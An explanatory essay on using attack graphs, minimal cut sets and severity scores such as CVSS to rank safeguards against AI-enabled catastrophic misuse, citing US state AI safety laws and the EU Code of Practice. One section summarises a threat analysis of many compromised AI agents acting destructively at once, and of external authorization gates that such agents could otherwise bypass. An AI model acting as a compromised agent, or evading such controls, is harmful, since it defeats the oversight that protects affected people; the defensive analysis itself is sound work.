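# Finding chokepoints in pathways to AI-enabled catastrophe with attack graph methods

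## Attack paths, safeguards and the problem of ranking them

An attack graph is a diagram of the routes by which an attacker could reach a goal. Computer-security specialists have drawn them since the late 1990s to decide which weak points in a network to repair first. Some researchers now propose using similar methods to find which safeguards would do most to prevent attacks in which people could use artificial intelligence (AI) to make a biological weapon or disable a country's power and water systems. A safeguard is any measure that blocks, slows or exposes a step in an attack, or limits the harm it does. Whether diagrams that work for computer networks can rank safeguards against attacks with few precedents is disputed.

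### What the law counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass death or damage on a very large scale. Two American states have set numerical thresholds in law for something close to it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute that California enacted on September 29, 2025. The statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways: it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight,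 it commits a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same threshold as California's law in almost the same words, and adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Summaries of the California law, including Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, tend to describe the threshold as fifty deaths,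 but it is lower than that because serious injuries also count.

The legal category only partly overlaps with catastrophic misuse. A model that escapes its developer's control falls under both laws even if no human meant any harm. But a person who directs an AI system step by step through an attack on a power grid appears to fall outside the cyberattack clause, however many people die, because a human supervised the conduct. Both laws also exclude risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere. This exclusion is a rough legal version of what researchers call uplift, the increase in an attacker's chances, numbers or reach from using AI.

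A threshold of this sort determines which dangers a law covers but does not rank them. An attack that injures 60 people and a pandemic that kills millions both meet it. The two statutes require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (five to eight companies in California's case, by Brookings' count) to publish a framework describing how they test for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations (the legal word for safeguards) they apply, and how they review whether those are adequate. Neither law specifies which safeguards a developer should fund first.

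There are many possible safeguards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, gives eight examples for developers alone. A company can filter a model's training data, monitor what users ask, train the model to refuse certain requests, or restrict access to vetted users. Governments can pay for disease surveillance, stockpile protective equipment, require sellers of laboratory materials to check their customers, or harden power stations. Nobody can afford to do all of this at full strength, and safeguards can have other drawbacks. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that a careless safeguard against biological weapons can also strip a model of abilities that medical researchers need.

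*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that mature risk management systems in older industries usually include a model of the risk, which informs decisions about how much safety to aim for and how much to spend on it. By contrast, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. This research describes more sophisticated scenarios than it used to, but offers few methods for assigning probabilities to them or comparing their importance, so it is hard to use for deciding which mitigations to prioritize.

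### A building with one vault

A burglary illustrates the vocabulary of attack graphs. A thief wants the money in a vault. The thief can enter the building through the front door, a loading door or a roof window. All three lead to the same corridor, which leads to the vault. The thief can open the vault with a stolen combination or a heavy drill.

An attack path is a sequence of steps that takes the attacker from a starting position to the goal, such as "front door, corridor, combination". Three entrances and two ways of opening the vault make six paths. An attack graph shows all six in a single diagram, where the corridor appears only once because every path shares it. The graph includes only the paths its author has identified, so it would omit a tunnel from the cellar next door that nobody had noticed.

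An attack tree arranges the same facts by purpose. The goal, "take the money", is at the top. Below it are three sub-goals, "get in", "pass along the corridor" and "open the vault", joined by AND because the thief must achieve all of them. "Get in" splits into the three entrances, joined by OR because any one is enough, and "open the vault" splits in the same way into combination and drill. The defender can defeat an AND by blocking any one of its branches, but must block every branch to defeat an OR.

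A cut is a set of steps that closes every path when all of them are blocked. The three entrances form a cut, the corridor is a cut by itself, and drilling the vault and stealing its combination together form another. Each of these is also a minimal cut set, meaning that no step can be dropped from it without reopening a path. If one of the three entrances is left unlocked, for example, two paths reopen. The corridor and the front door together are a cut but not a minimal one, because guarding the corridor already closes every path.

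"Minimum cut" can mean the smallest cut or the cheapest one, and these can be different sets of steps. The smallest cut here is the corridor, a single step. But if a corridor guard costs $50,000 a year, securing the vault against both methods costs $30,000, and a good lock costs $2,000 a year for each of the three entrances, then the cheapest cut is the three locks, at $6,000 a year.

The corridor is a chokepoint because every path runs through it. A step that most paths share is also called a chokepoint. Drilling is a bottleneck, a step that is hard or expensive for the attacker whether or not other paths avoid it. It takes hours, skill and noisy equipment, but a thief who has the combination never needs to drill. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but a defender who confuses them can waste a lot of money. Walking down the corridor is the thief's easiest step, yet a guard there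 blocks every path. A thicker vault door makes drilling, the hardest step, even harder but does not stop a thief who has the combination.

A severity score rates how bad an outcome or a weakness would be, without considering the paths that lead to it. An inspector without a floor plan can still walk around the building and score the broken latch on the roof window nine out of ten and the ageing lock on the loading door five. This takes an afternoon, and the owner of forty buildings can compare them all on one scale. But if the owner repairs only the window, four of the six paths remain.

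### Where the diagrams come from

Security borrowed the logic of AND and OR from the study of accidents. Jackson and colleagues identify the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the component failures and human errors that could combine to produce it. An event tree works forwards from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Engineers assign a probability to each small event, then use the trees to calculate the probability of the accident.

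The term "minimal cut set" changed its meaning between fault trees and attack graphs. In a fault tree, it is a set of failures that together cause the accident, none of which can be left out. For the burglary, one such set would be "front door forced, corridor passed, combination known". In an attack graph, it is a set of steps that the defender can block to make the theft impossible, again with none that can be left out.

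The subject matter also changed. Whether a valve fails does not depend on which other valves engineers have reinforced, so fault trees did not need to represent adaptive attackers. An adaptive attacker sees or guesses which safeguards exist and changes route accordingly, as when a thief who finds the front door locked tries the loading door.

Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey of more than thirty such methods, date the move of tree methods into security to 1991, when Weiss published the first "threat logic tree", which laid out the ways of gaining administrator privileges on a Unix computer. The name "attack tree" appeared in a 1998 paper by Salter and others, although most people credit the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whose 1999 article made the idea popular. Weiss had already proposed a way to calculate with the trees,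 in which the analyst gives each basic action a value, such as its cost, and combines the values up to the goal. Kordy and colleagues observe that this works for simple quantities such as cost, time or attacker skill. Probabilities are harder to handle because the analyst must add assumptions, for example that the basic actions are independent.

Cynthia Phillips and Laura Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories described one of the first attack graphs for computer networks in 1998. Each point in their graph stands for a stage of the attack, such as control over a particular machine, and each line stands for an action that moves the attacker to the next stage. Severity scores developed separately in the same field, and specialists now have a standard system for rating individual software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

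### Who now asks for pathway analysis

The most explicit request comes from the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, which concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Samwald and colleagues, who chaired the drafting, ask these companies to write scenarios for each systemic risk and then carry out "systemic risk modelling", defined as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk from a model might materialise. Every company must consider risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and large-scale cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Unlike in California and New York, a cyberattack counts even when a human attacker directs it.

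Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that a company can show it complies with the AI Act by following the Code. The publication lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The Code requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk modelling but names no specific method, such as attack trees. Its glossary describes the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Jackson and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on which methods are state of the art, and that SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 also leave the details of risk assessment largely open. *A Call for Better Risk Modelling*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,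 argues that academics and civil society can raise the standard for companies by improving the methods.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that develops risk models, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies often overlook risk modelling and typically just compare a model's test results with a capability threshold. Touzet and colleagues object to that practice because a capability is a source of risk, so a test score should be an input to a risk model, not a substitute for its result. Their point is sound, but Papadatos co-wrote both their paper and the one by Jackson and colleagues, so these sources are not fully independent.

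The Code also requires an estimate of each risk's probability and severity, but a company may give it as a probability distribution, a matrix, or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". A company could trace every pathway carefully and then report only one word, which would not help it choose between safeguards.

### Four ways to choose

People who make or advise on that choice give four different answers, and the example of the building with the vault is enough to show how the answers differ.

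Some analysts look for the cheapest set of safeguards that blocks every path, and fund all of it. With the figures above, that set is three good locks, and money spent on anything else is wasted as long as one entrance stays open. Those who prefer to score severity reply that floor plans are slow to draw and often incomplete, while a list of the worst outcomes and the worst weaknesses is available at once, so they would start with the roof window.

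A third group objects that safeguards rarely block a step completely. A lock turns some thieves away and delays others. These analysts therefore estimate how likely an attacker is to complete each step, or how much it would cost them, with and without a given safeguard. They then fund whatever most reduces the risk from the whole attack for the money. Where records of past attacks are scarce, many of these estimates come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists.

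Advocates of defence in depth expect every safeguard to fail at some point and every diagram to omit a route. They want several independent layers, so that no single failure defeats the whole defence. In the building, they would lock the entrances, guard the corridor and secure the vault, and they would not let the guard hold the keys or know the combination. These measures cost $86,000 a year, compared with $6,000 for the locks alone.

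## The case for cutting every path

Analysts who fund the cheapest complete set of safeguards rely on the defining property of a cut, which is that no path in the graph can succeed once the defender blocks every step in the cut. This holds whether thieves prefer the front door or the roof window, and however many try, so the defender never has to estimate how likely any path is.

Cutting every path doesn't require estimating how likely each attack is, which is a considerable advantage for catastrophic misuse. An insurer can look up how often burglars force front doors, but attacks that kill on a very large scale are so rare that no comparable data exist. The same gap appears in ordinary computer security, where Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) note in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that the data for estimating probabilities may not exist when a vulnerability is new. In one half of the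 paper, they leave probabilities out and look for the smallest set of measures that would "guarantee the safety of the system".

A complete cut also works against an attacker who adapts, as long as the attacker uses only paths in the graph. If all three entrances have good locks, a thief gains nothing by switching from one to another.

Imperfect locks still give a guarantee, though a weaker one. Suppose each of the three locks has at most a 2% chance of letting the thief through. The thief must get past at least one of them to succeed, so his overall chance is at most 6%, whatever happens in the corridor or at the vault. The owner still needs to estimate probabilities, but only for the three steps in the cut.

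John Lambert, a security executive at Microsoft, described the thinking behind this approach: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs" (quoted in Ngo, 2026, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*). The argument has two weak points. A graph offers no protection on a route that its author missed, and the defender must be able to block the chosen steps. Computer network researchers have struggled with the second problem for more than twenty years, and much of their work is about which cuts a defender can carry out.

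### What the nodes and edges stand for

Mathematicians call the points of a graph nodes and the lines between them edges. In *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, Wachter (2023) surveyed 70 named types of model and found that researchers give nodes and edges quite different meanings.

In a state graph, each node is a snapshot of the whole network: which programs run on which machines, which machines can connect to each other, and how much control the attacker has over each one. Each edge is an action by the attacker that changes one snapshot into another. Jha and colleagues use state graphs and call each action an atomic attack. Every atomic attack has preconditions and effects. For example, the preconditions might be that the attacker has an account on one machine and that this machine can reach a second one running a faulty program. The effect is that the attacker controls the second machine.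 A path is a chain of atomic attacks from the initial snapshot to one where the attacker has reached the goal.

A dependency graph breaks the snapshots into individual facts. Each node is either one of these facts, such as "the attacker has an account on machine 1", or an exploit, meaning the use of one particular weakness. The edges show which facts each exploit requires and which new facts it produces. These graphs are far smaller. Ten facts that can each be true or false give up to 1,024 snapshots, but only ten fact nodes. Callahan, Curry and colleagues (2020) write in *FASHION* that state graphs make analysis simpler but grow exponentially with the network, while dependency graphs stay compact but make the overall risk difficult to calculate.

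In other models, the nodes are machines or user accounts, and an edge means that an attacker who controls one could take over the next. A survey of more than 180 studies, cited by Ngo, found over 90 definitions of attack graphs and attack trees, so a result about one kind of graph may not hold for another. The defender's options also differ. The defender cuts a state graph by taking actions away from the attacker, but can cut a dependency graph by removing facts, such as a connection between two machines, which is closer to what a network administrator does in practice.

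### How software generates the graph

Around 2000, red teams (specialists who attack an organisation's systems with its permission) drew attack graphs by hand. Jha and colleagues considered this tedious and error-prone, and impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes. They automated the process with a model checker, a program engineers use to verify designs.

An engineer gives a model checker a description of a system with a finite number of possible states and a property that should always hold, such as "two trains are never on the same stretch of track". The checker either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates it. Jha and colleagues described a computer network in this way and used the property "the intruder never gains full control of the database machine", so any counterexample was a successful attack.

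An ordinary model checker stops at one counterexample, so Jha and colleagues modified one called NuSMV to collect them all. The program first finds every state that the intruder can reach from the start. It then discards the states from which the intruder can no longer reach the goal, and keeps the actions that link the remaining states. The researchers proved that the resulting graph contains every attack possible in the model and nothing irrelevant to an attack, but this guarantee covers only the system as people described it.

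The example network had two machines, a firewall, and an intrusion detection system that raises an alarm when it recognises an attack. The intruder could use four kinds of atomic attack, and the software also tested which of them the intruder could do without. Removing any one of three kinds would close every route to the database. Without the fourth, the intruder could still reach the database but could not avoid setting off the alarm. This illustrates the structural argument, because the analysts identified three chokepoints without estimating any probabilities.

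The graphs grow quickly. When the researchers added two machines, four more kinds of atomic attack, several vulnerabilities and adjustable firewall settings, the software produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik doubted in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002) that a model checker could handle a realistic set of exploits on even a modest-sized network.

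Later dependency graphs avoid much of this growth. They commonly assume monotonicity, meaning that the attacker never has to give up an earlier gain to make progress. Software can then record each gain once, without tracking every possible order of gains. The assumption suits computer intrusions fairly well, because an intruder who has a password usually keeps it, but it would be less suitable for attacks that use up money or materials.

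Automation also depends on what inputs are available. Scanning tools list the programs on each machine, and public catalogues describe the known flaws in those programs. No scanner can list the steps of a biological attack, so people have to supply them.

### The cheapest cut in an ordinary graph

Once the graph exists, the defender has to find the cut that takes the least effort. The max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in 1956, solves this problem for ordinary graphs, where the attacker needs one unbroken route and each edge takes separate effort to remove.

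We can picture each step in the burglary as a pipe whose width equals the cost of blocking that step. Water flows from the street to the money. All of it must cross every cut, so the flow can never exceed the total width of any cut, including the cheapest. According to the theorem, the largest possible flow equals the cost of the cheapest cut.

In the building, each of the three entrances can carry $2,000 of flow, the corridor can carry $50,000, and the two ways of opening the vault can carry $30,000 together. The largest flow is therefore $6,000, which fills the entrances and leaves spare capacity behind them. The three entrances are the cheapest cut, because any cut must cost at least as much as the flow.

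A computer finds the answer by repeatedly finding a route with spare capacity and pushing as much flow along it as will fit, rerouting earlier flow where that helps. When no route has room left, it marks every point it can still reach from the start through pipes with spare capacity or by rerouting earlier flow. The full pipes that lead out of this region form a cut with the smallest total width. If the defender cannot block a step, the analyst gives its pipe unlimited width. If the flow is then unlimited, some route consists entirely of such steps, so no cut exists.

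This works quickly even on large graphs, but attacks and safeguards often do not fit its two assumptions.

In an ordinary graph, an attacker can reach a state through any one of the edges leading to it. This assumption fails when the attacker needs several things that come from different places. Suppose the manager knows half of the vault's combination and the owner knows the other half. The thief must steal both halves, so the defender needs to protect only one. An ordinary graph would show two edges leading to "combination known", as if either half were enough, and the flow calculation would include the cost of protecting both.

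An attack tree uses AND to show that an attacker needs several steps together. If the branches share no steps, finding the cheapest set of safeguards is easy. The analyst combines values up the tree, as Weiss did, taking the cheapest branch at each AND and adding the branches together at each OR. Kordy and colleagues note that most tree calculations take time proportional to the size of the tree. The calculation is harder when one step feeds into several branches, as happens in most realistic attacks. The cheapest safeguard for one branch may then be a poor choice overall, because a slightly more expensive one would have closed another branch too. Kordy and colleagues observe that the time needed can in theory grow exponentially, although they consider it acceptable in practice.

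The other assumption fails when one safeguard blocks many steps. A software update can remove the same flaw from five hundred machines, yet the flow calculation would count the cost of the update five hundred times. Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012) point out in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs* that patching many systems may cost nearly the same as patching one. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse often block many steps too. When a company trains a model to refuse a certain kind of request, the refusals apply on every path that includes such a request.

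### Minimum critical sets

Jha and colleagues worked out how hard the problem becomes when one measure can remove a step everywhere it appears. They describe each complete path by the set of atomic attacks it uses. A set of attacks is critical if it contains at least one attack from every path, because denying the intruder those attacks breaks every path. A minimum critical set is a critical set with the fewest attacks.

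Suppose that three paths use attacks A and B, attacks B and C, and attacks A and C. No single attack appears in all three, so the defender must remove two, and any two will do. Finding the fewest items that include at least one from every set in a collection is called the minimum hitting set problem. Jha and colleagues proved that finding a minimum critical set is equivalent to this problem. One complication is that a small attack graph can represent a huge collection of sets. A graph with twenty optional steps in a row fits on one page but contains more than a million combinations of steps.

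The same team had proved in an earlier paper that the problem is NP-complete. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every problem in this class quickly as the problems get larger, and most expect that none exists. A computer can, however, quickly find a minimal critical set, meaning one from which no attack can be removed without reopening a path. It starts with every attack in the set and drops each one in turn if the rest still close every path. The result may still be far larger than the smallest critical set.

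Checking a proposed set of safeguards is easy too. The computer deletes every edge that the safeguards would block and looks for a remaining route to the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The only difficulty is the number of possible combinations to search. Twenty candidate safeguards give about a million combinations, and an ordinary computer can check them all for a graph of a few hundred edges. NP-completeness is therefore no great obstacle for graphs that people draw by hand, which is how most analyses of catastrophic misuse begin, though it matters for corporate networks with thousands of possible repairs.

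For large graphs, Jha and colleagues offer a greedy algorithm, which makes the best immediate choice at each stage. It selects the atomic attack that appears in the largest number of path sets, removes that attack from the graph, recounts, and repeats until no path remains. The answer may be larger than necessary, but the researchers proved a limit on how much larger. If the most common attack appears in *d* path sets, the greedy answer is at most

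1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*

times the size of the smallest one. For *d* = 10 this is about 2.9, and for *d* = 1,000 it is about 7.5. These are worst cases. Even so, a defender with a fixed budget would care a great deal whether a complete defence takes four measures or twelve. The counting is fast when the graph has no loops and no path uses the same atomic attack twice, and Jha and colleagues regard these as reasonable conditions for their networks.

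Defenders buy measures such as a software upgrade or a new detection tool, and one measure may remove several atomic attacks. Jha and colleagues first find a small set of attacks to remove, then look for the fewest measures that remove all of them, which is another hitting set problem. This two-stage approach can miss the smallest set of measures, because a single measure might remove a larger set of attacks that also cuts every path. Their method also ignores what each measure costs.

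### From fewest steps to lowest cost

Later research on network hardening, which means changing a network's set-up so that attacks fail, considered the cost and practicality of defences. Noel, Jajodia and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, computed which sets of measures protect critical machines, rather than checking whether a given set does. The measures set the network's initial conditions, which are the facts that are true before an attack begins. Wang, Noel and Jajodia (2006) argued that cuts made only of initial conditions are easier to enforce, because an administrator can disable each one independently. Albanese, Jajodia and Noel later dropped the assumption that conditions can be changed independently, since a single administrative action often changes several at once.

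*Methods and systems for determining hardening strategies*, a patent by the same three researchers (Albanese, Jajodia and Noel, 2015), shows why this matters with a small example. An attacker's computer can connect to two machines, and the attacker wants full control of machine 2. The patent lists three routes, one of which goes directly through the file-transfer service on machine 2. The other two first take over machine 1, through either its file-transfer service or its remote-login service, and then use the file-transfer service on machine 2 from machine 1.

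All three routes end with the same exploit on machine 2, so that exploit is a chokepoint. But the administrator in the example cannot directly remove it. Anyone with an ordinary account on the machine can use the exploit, and the earlier steps provide that account. Patching the underlying flaw would cut all three routes in one step, but the example does not include a patch among the available actions. Several of the minimal critical sets in this graph have the same problem. Albanese and colleagues call them theoretically sound but perhaps not "practically enforceable".

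The administrator can switch off only the four connections that exist at the start. Switching off either of two combinations closes every route. The first is the two connections to the file-transfer service on machine 2, one from the attacker's computer and one from machine 1. The second is all three connections from the attacker's computer. The first combination has fewer connections, but the administrator cannot switch connections off one by one and has only three actions to choose from.

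| Action | Connections it removes | Cost | Closes every route alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the file-transfer service on machine 2 | Attacker to machine 2; machine 1 to machine 2 | 20 | Yes |
| Block all traffic from the attacker's computer | Attacker to machine 1 (file transfer and remote login); attacker to machine 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Stop the remote-login service on machine 1 | Attacker to machine 1 (remote login) | 15 | No |

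Blocking the attacker's computer cuts every path at the lowest cost, 10. Removing the pair of connections that looked like a smaller cut costs 20, because it requires shutting down a service that legitimate users need. The third action costs more than 10 and closes only one route.

The example also shows that a cut's effectiveness depends on what the graph includes. Blocking the attacker's computer is easy and cuts every path because the graph contains one attacker at one known address. If the attacker could move to another address, that block would fail, but stopping the file-transfer service on machine 2 would still work.

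Finding the cheapest package in a large network is as intractable as finding the smallest one, so Albanese and colleagues also approximate. Their algorithm works forward from the initial conditions and keeps a list of the cheapest defences against each successive step. The number it keeps, *k*, controls the trade-off between speed and the quality of the result.

In a second example in the patent, the attacker can reach the goal through either of two exploits. Action 1 stops one and action 3 stops the other, at a cost of 10 each. Action 2 stops both at a cost of 18. If the algorithm keeps only the cheapest defence at each step (*k* = 1), it chooses actions 1 and 3, for a total of 20. If it keeps two (*k* = 2), it finds action 2. For certain values of *k*, the running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the graph. The worst-case error when *k* is 1 rises with the depth of the graph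 and the number of edges leading into each node, although the researchers report much smaller errors in practice.

Albanese and colleagues let administrators assign costs, provided that doing nothing has zero cost, disabling more conditions never costs less, and two actions together never cost more than the sum of their separate costs. Callahan and colleagues object that approaches of this kind leave it unclear where the numbers should come from. They measure the cost of a safeguard by the legitimate traffic it blocks.

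In their illustration, four hosts exchange traffic of different economic value. The easiest way to close every attack path is to block the one outside connection that the attacker must use to get in, but this connection also carries the most valuable traffic. When their software weighs security against usefulness, it leaves the connection open and blocks two less valuable internal ones. The attacker can still break into the first host but cannot go further. The cut is incomplete because the defenders accept the loss of one machine to keep the network useful.

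### What happens in large corporate networks

The most extensive practical test of these ideas concerns Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions on Windows networks. Ngo reports that up to 90% of Fortune 500 companies use it. In an Active Directory attack graph, the nodes are user accounts, computers and security groups. An edge runs from one node to another if whoever controls the first could gain control of the second, for example because one account can reset another's password. Attackers usually target Domain Admin, the role with full control over the network. Both attackers and defenders use tools such as BloodHound, which build the graph automatically from the directory's records.

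Microsoft's recommended design for such networks amounts to a complete cut. Administrators sort every account and machine into tiers, with the most powerful in Tier 0. Higher tiers may control lower ones, but not the reverse. Administrators also must not log in to a lower-tier machine with a higher-tier account, because the login can leave credentials there for an intruder to steal. If everyone follows both rules, no path leads from a lower tier to Tier 0.

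Tiering rules would close every path if people obeyed them, but people do not follow them for long, and ordinary work reopens the paths one at a time. Employees with several jobs collect permissions across tiers, old permissions survive, and busy administrators log in to ordinary machines. Ngo cites a report that about 70% of users in the networks surveyed had at least one path to Tier 0, which is strong evidence against treating a cut as permanent.

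Repairing the damage means cutting edges in graphs that, Ngo writes, commonly have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges. Disconnecting low-level accounts from Tier 0 resembles the minimum cut problem, but an algorithm that can cut any edge will recommend removing permissions that the company needs. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) emphasises that defenders cannot block every edge, and that blocking is expensive because someone may have to audit a permission before revoking it. Ngo adds that a complete cut is sometimes impossible because some edges must stay or the cut would exceed the budget.

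Much of the research therefore aims only to make the best use of a limited number of changes. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) derives optimal blocking policies for defenders who attach different values to closing paths of different lengths. Closing as many paths as possible is a special case. Other researchers try to make the attacker's shortest path as long as possible, or to reduce the number of ordinary accounts that have any path to Domain Admin. These problems are also hard in general, but many real Active Directory graphs are nearly tree-shaped, and algorithms that exploit this can handle networks of realistic size.

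Ngo's own work addresses some of the remaining practical problems. Where defenders cannot close a path, he studies where to place decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them. He also found that a plan optimal for one snapshot of a network performed poorly as people logged in and out, so he redesigned the method to choose defences that work well across many snapshots.

Another model relies on the administrator's knowledge of which steps can be removed. The software shows the administrator one attack path at a time as a multiple-choice question, and the administrator picks a step to remove. This continues until no path is left or the software reaches the question limit. With enough questions, the procedure eliminates every path. Finding the best order of questions is computationally intractable, so the software uses approximations for large networks.

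This method drops an assumption that weakens many of the earlier ones, that defenders know in advance which steps they can block. It is also the easiest to imagine using outside computing, since officials and companies considering safeguards often learn that a measure is unworkable only when they ask the people who would have to carry it out. Ngo contrasts all these methods with commercial tools that score each edge separately by how many accounts can use it to reach Tier 0. He argues that cutting edges from such a ranked list often fails to break the paths.

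### A cut for compromised AI agents

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies minimal cut sets to a scenario in which a large population of compromised AI agents takes destructive action at the same time. These agents are systems in which a language model can act through tools such as email, files and cloud accounts. Researchers have demonstrated the components separately, but Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence up to August 5, 2026. He warns that even strong evidence for each step is not evidence that the steps have occurred together.

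Matsuoka groups the attacker's routes into three families. Six events are common to all three, so reliably preventing any one of them would close every route in the model. He derives two further minimal cut sets, of two and three events, which concern how the compromise reaches many agents. Defenders need these combinations only if they cannot reliably prevent any of the six common events. Measures that block only one family leave the others open, and Matsuoka shows that neither scanning models before release nor filtering the text that agents receive is a complete defence.

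The most important single cut is an authorization gate outside the model, a separate system that approves or refuses consequential actions such as deleting a company's files. If the gate is reliable, it stops the harmful action on every route, even when the defenders do not know how or when an agent became compromised. Another single cut is offline recovery, which uses backups that the agents cannot reach. These backups keep the first deletion from becoming lasting damage across the whole population of agents, although they do not undo it.

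Mathematically, all six single cuts are equally good, but Matsuoka warns that defenders cannot enforce them all equally well. Three require people to recognise hidden problems in a model or in the material it reads, and people may miss some. Defenders can control the other three (authority over actions, access to valuable targets, and recovery) with fixed rules that ordinary software applies. These controls must be fully independent of the model, because a compromised model could ignore a list of permissions that it interprets itself.

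Some of the six events appear in every route partly because of how Matsuoka defines the outcome. He analyses lasting damage on a very large scale, so a failure of recovery is necessary almost by definition. The cut is therefore valid, but it is less of a discovery than the three indispensable attacks that Jha and colleagues' software found. The practical advice is still useful because it directs defenders to controls that work on all three families of routes rather than only one.

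Matsuoka does not recommend relying on a single cut, either. In his comparison of four ways to deploy agents, the hardened network blocks each family of routes at two or more points, all outside the model. In the theory of minimal cut sets, the extra blocks are unnecessary. They are useful only if any one block might fail. His cut sets also don't include the prices of the controls, so they show which combinations would be sufficient but not which is cheapest.

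## The case for scoring severity, and how it compares with path analysis

The methods for cutting paths all start from a graph, which someone has to draw and keep up to date. With severity scoring, the defender rates each outcome or weakness and deals with the worst first, without needing a graph.

### Why people score severity

Scoring takes little enough effort that it can mostly keep up with new flaws. Martinuz and Ceravolo report in *Ties at the Top* (2026) that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of known software flaws, published 39,917 entries between March 17 and December 31, 2025, or about 138 a day. Someone, often the company that makes the software, rates each flaw, and every organisation that runs the software can reuse the rating. An attack graph describes a single network, so each organisation needs its own and has to redo it when the network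 changes. About 18% of the 2025 flaws still had no usable score a month after publication.

Scores also put different kinds of problems on one scale. A hospital can compare a flaw in its payroll program with one in its X-ray machines, although no attack path connects the two. Similarly, a government could rank a pandemic above a regional blackout by likely deaths, without knowing how anyone would cause either. NVD's guidance page, *Vulnerability Metrics*, describes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as well suited to industries and governments that need consistent severity scores, but warns that it "is not a measure of risk".

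Missing a route does not make a severity score wrong. An attack graph of a bank is wrong if it leaves out a tunnel to the vault, but the tunnel does not change how much money the vault holds.

Another reason to look at severity alone is that some outcomes are irreversible. A building's owner who guesses wrong about which door thieves prefer can correct the guess after several burglaries, but nobody can test a guess about a pandemic beforehand or correct it after millions of people have died. Someone who distrusts the probabilities may therefore prefer to guard against the worst outcomes, however unlikely they seem. Jackson and colleagues connect this reasoning to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit certain dangers outright instead of trying to manage them.

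Precaution of this kind still needs a limit, because no government can afford full protection against every terrible outcome.

### How CVSS builds a score

CVSS is the most widely studied severity score, and it illustrates what goes into such a number. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns the system. The official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), starts from a base score, which an analyst derives from eleven ratings.

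Five of the ratings describe how hard the flaw is to exploit:

- whether the attacker can strike from across the internet or must be closer, up to physically touching the machine;
- whether the attacker must get around built-in defences;
- whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as exact timing;
- what account or privileges the attacker needs beforehand;
- whether another person has to do something, such as open a file.

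The other six describe the damage. Three cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system that contains the flaw, and three cover the same properties of other systems the attack affects.

Analysts assume conditions that favour the attacker, including full knowledge of the flaw and whatever software setup the attack needs. Remote attacks score higher than local ones because more people could carry them out. The base score therefore includes a rough judgement of how easy a step is, but it covers only that step.

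FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how FIRST then turned combinations of ratings into scores. With some optional ratings included, there are about 15 million combinations, far too many for people to rank. FIRST sorted them into 270 groups of similar severity and asked experts to compare the groups. An algorithm designed for ranking chess players converted the comparisons into a single order from least to most severe. FIRST set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical by averaging the judgments of five members of the CVSS working group. Clustering software then fitted the ordered groups to the available scores, which run from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1. Finally, FIRST made small adjustments so that changing a single rating would normally change the score.

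A CVSS score therefore ranks a flaw in an order that experts agreed on. A flaw that scores 8 is not twice as harmful as one that scores 4, so adding or averaging the scores along an attack path has no clear meaning.

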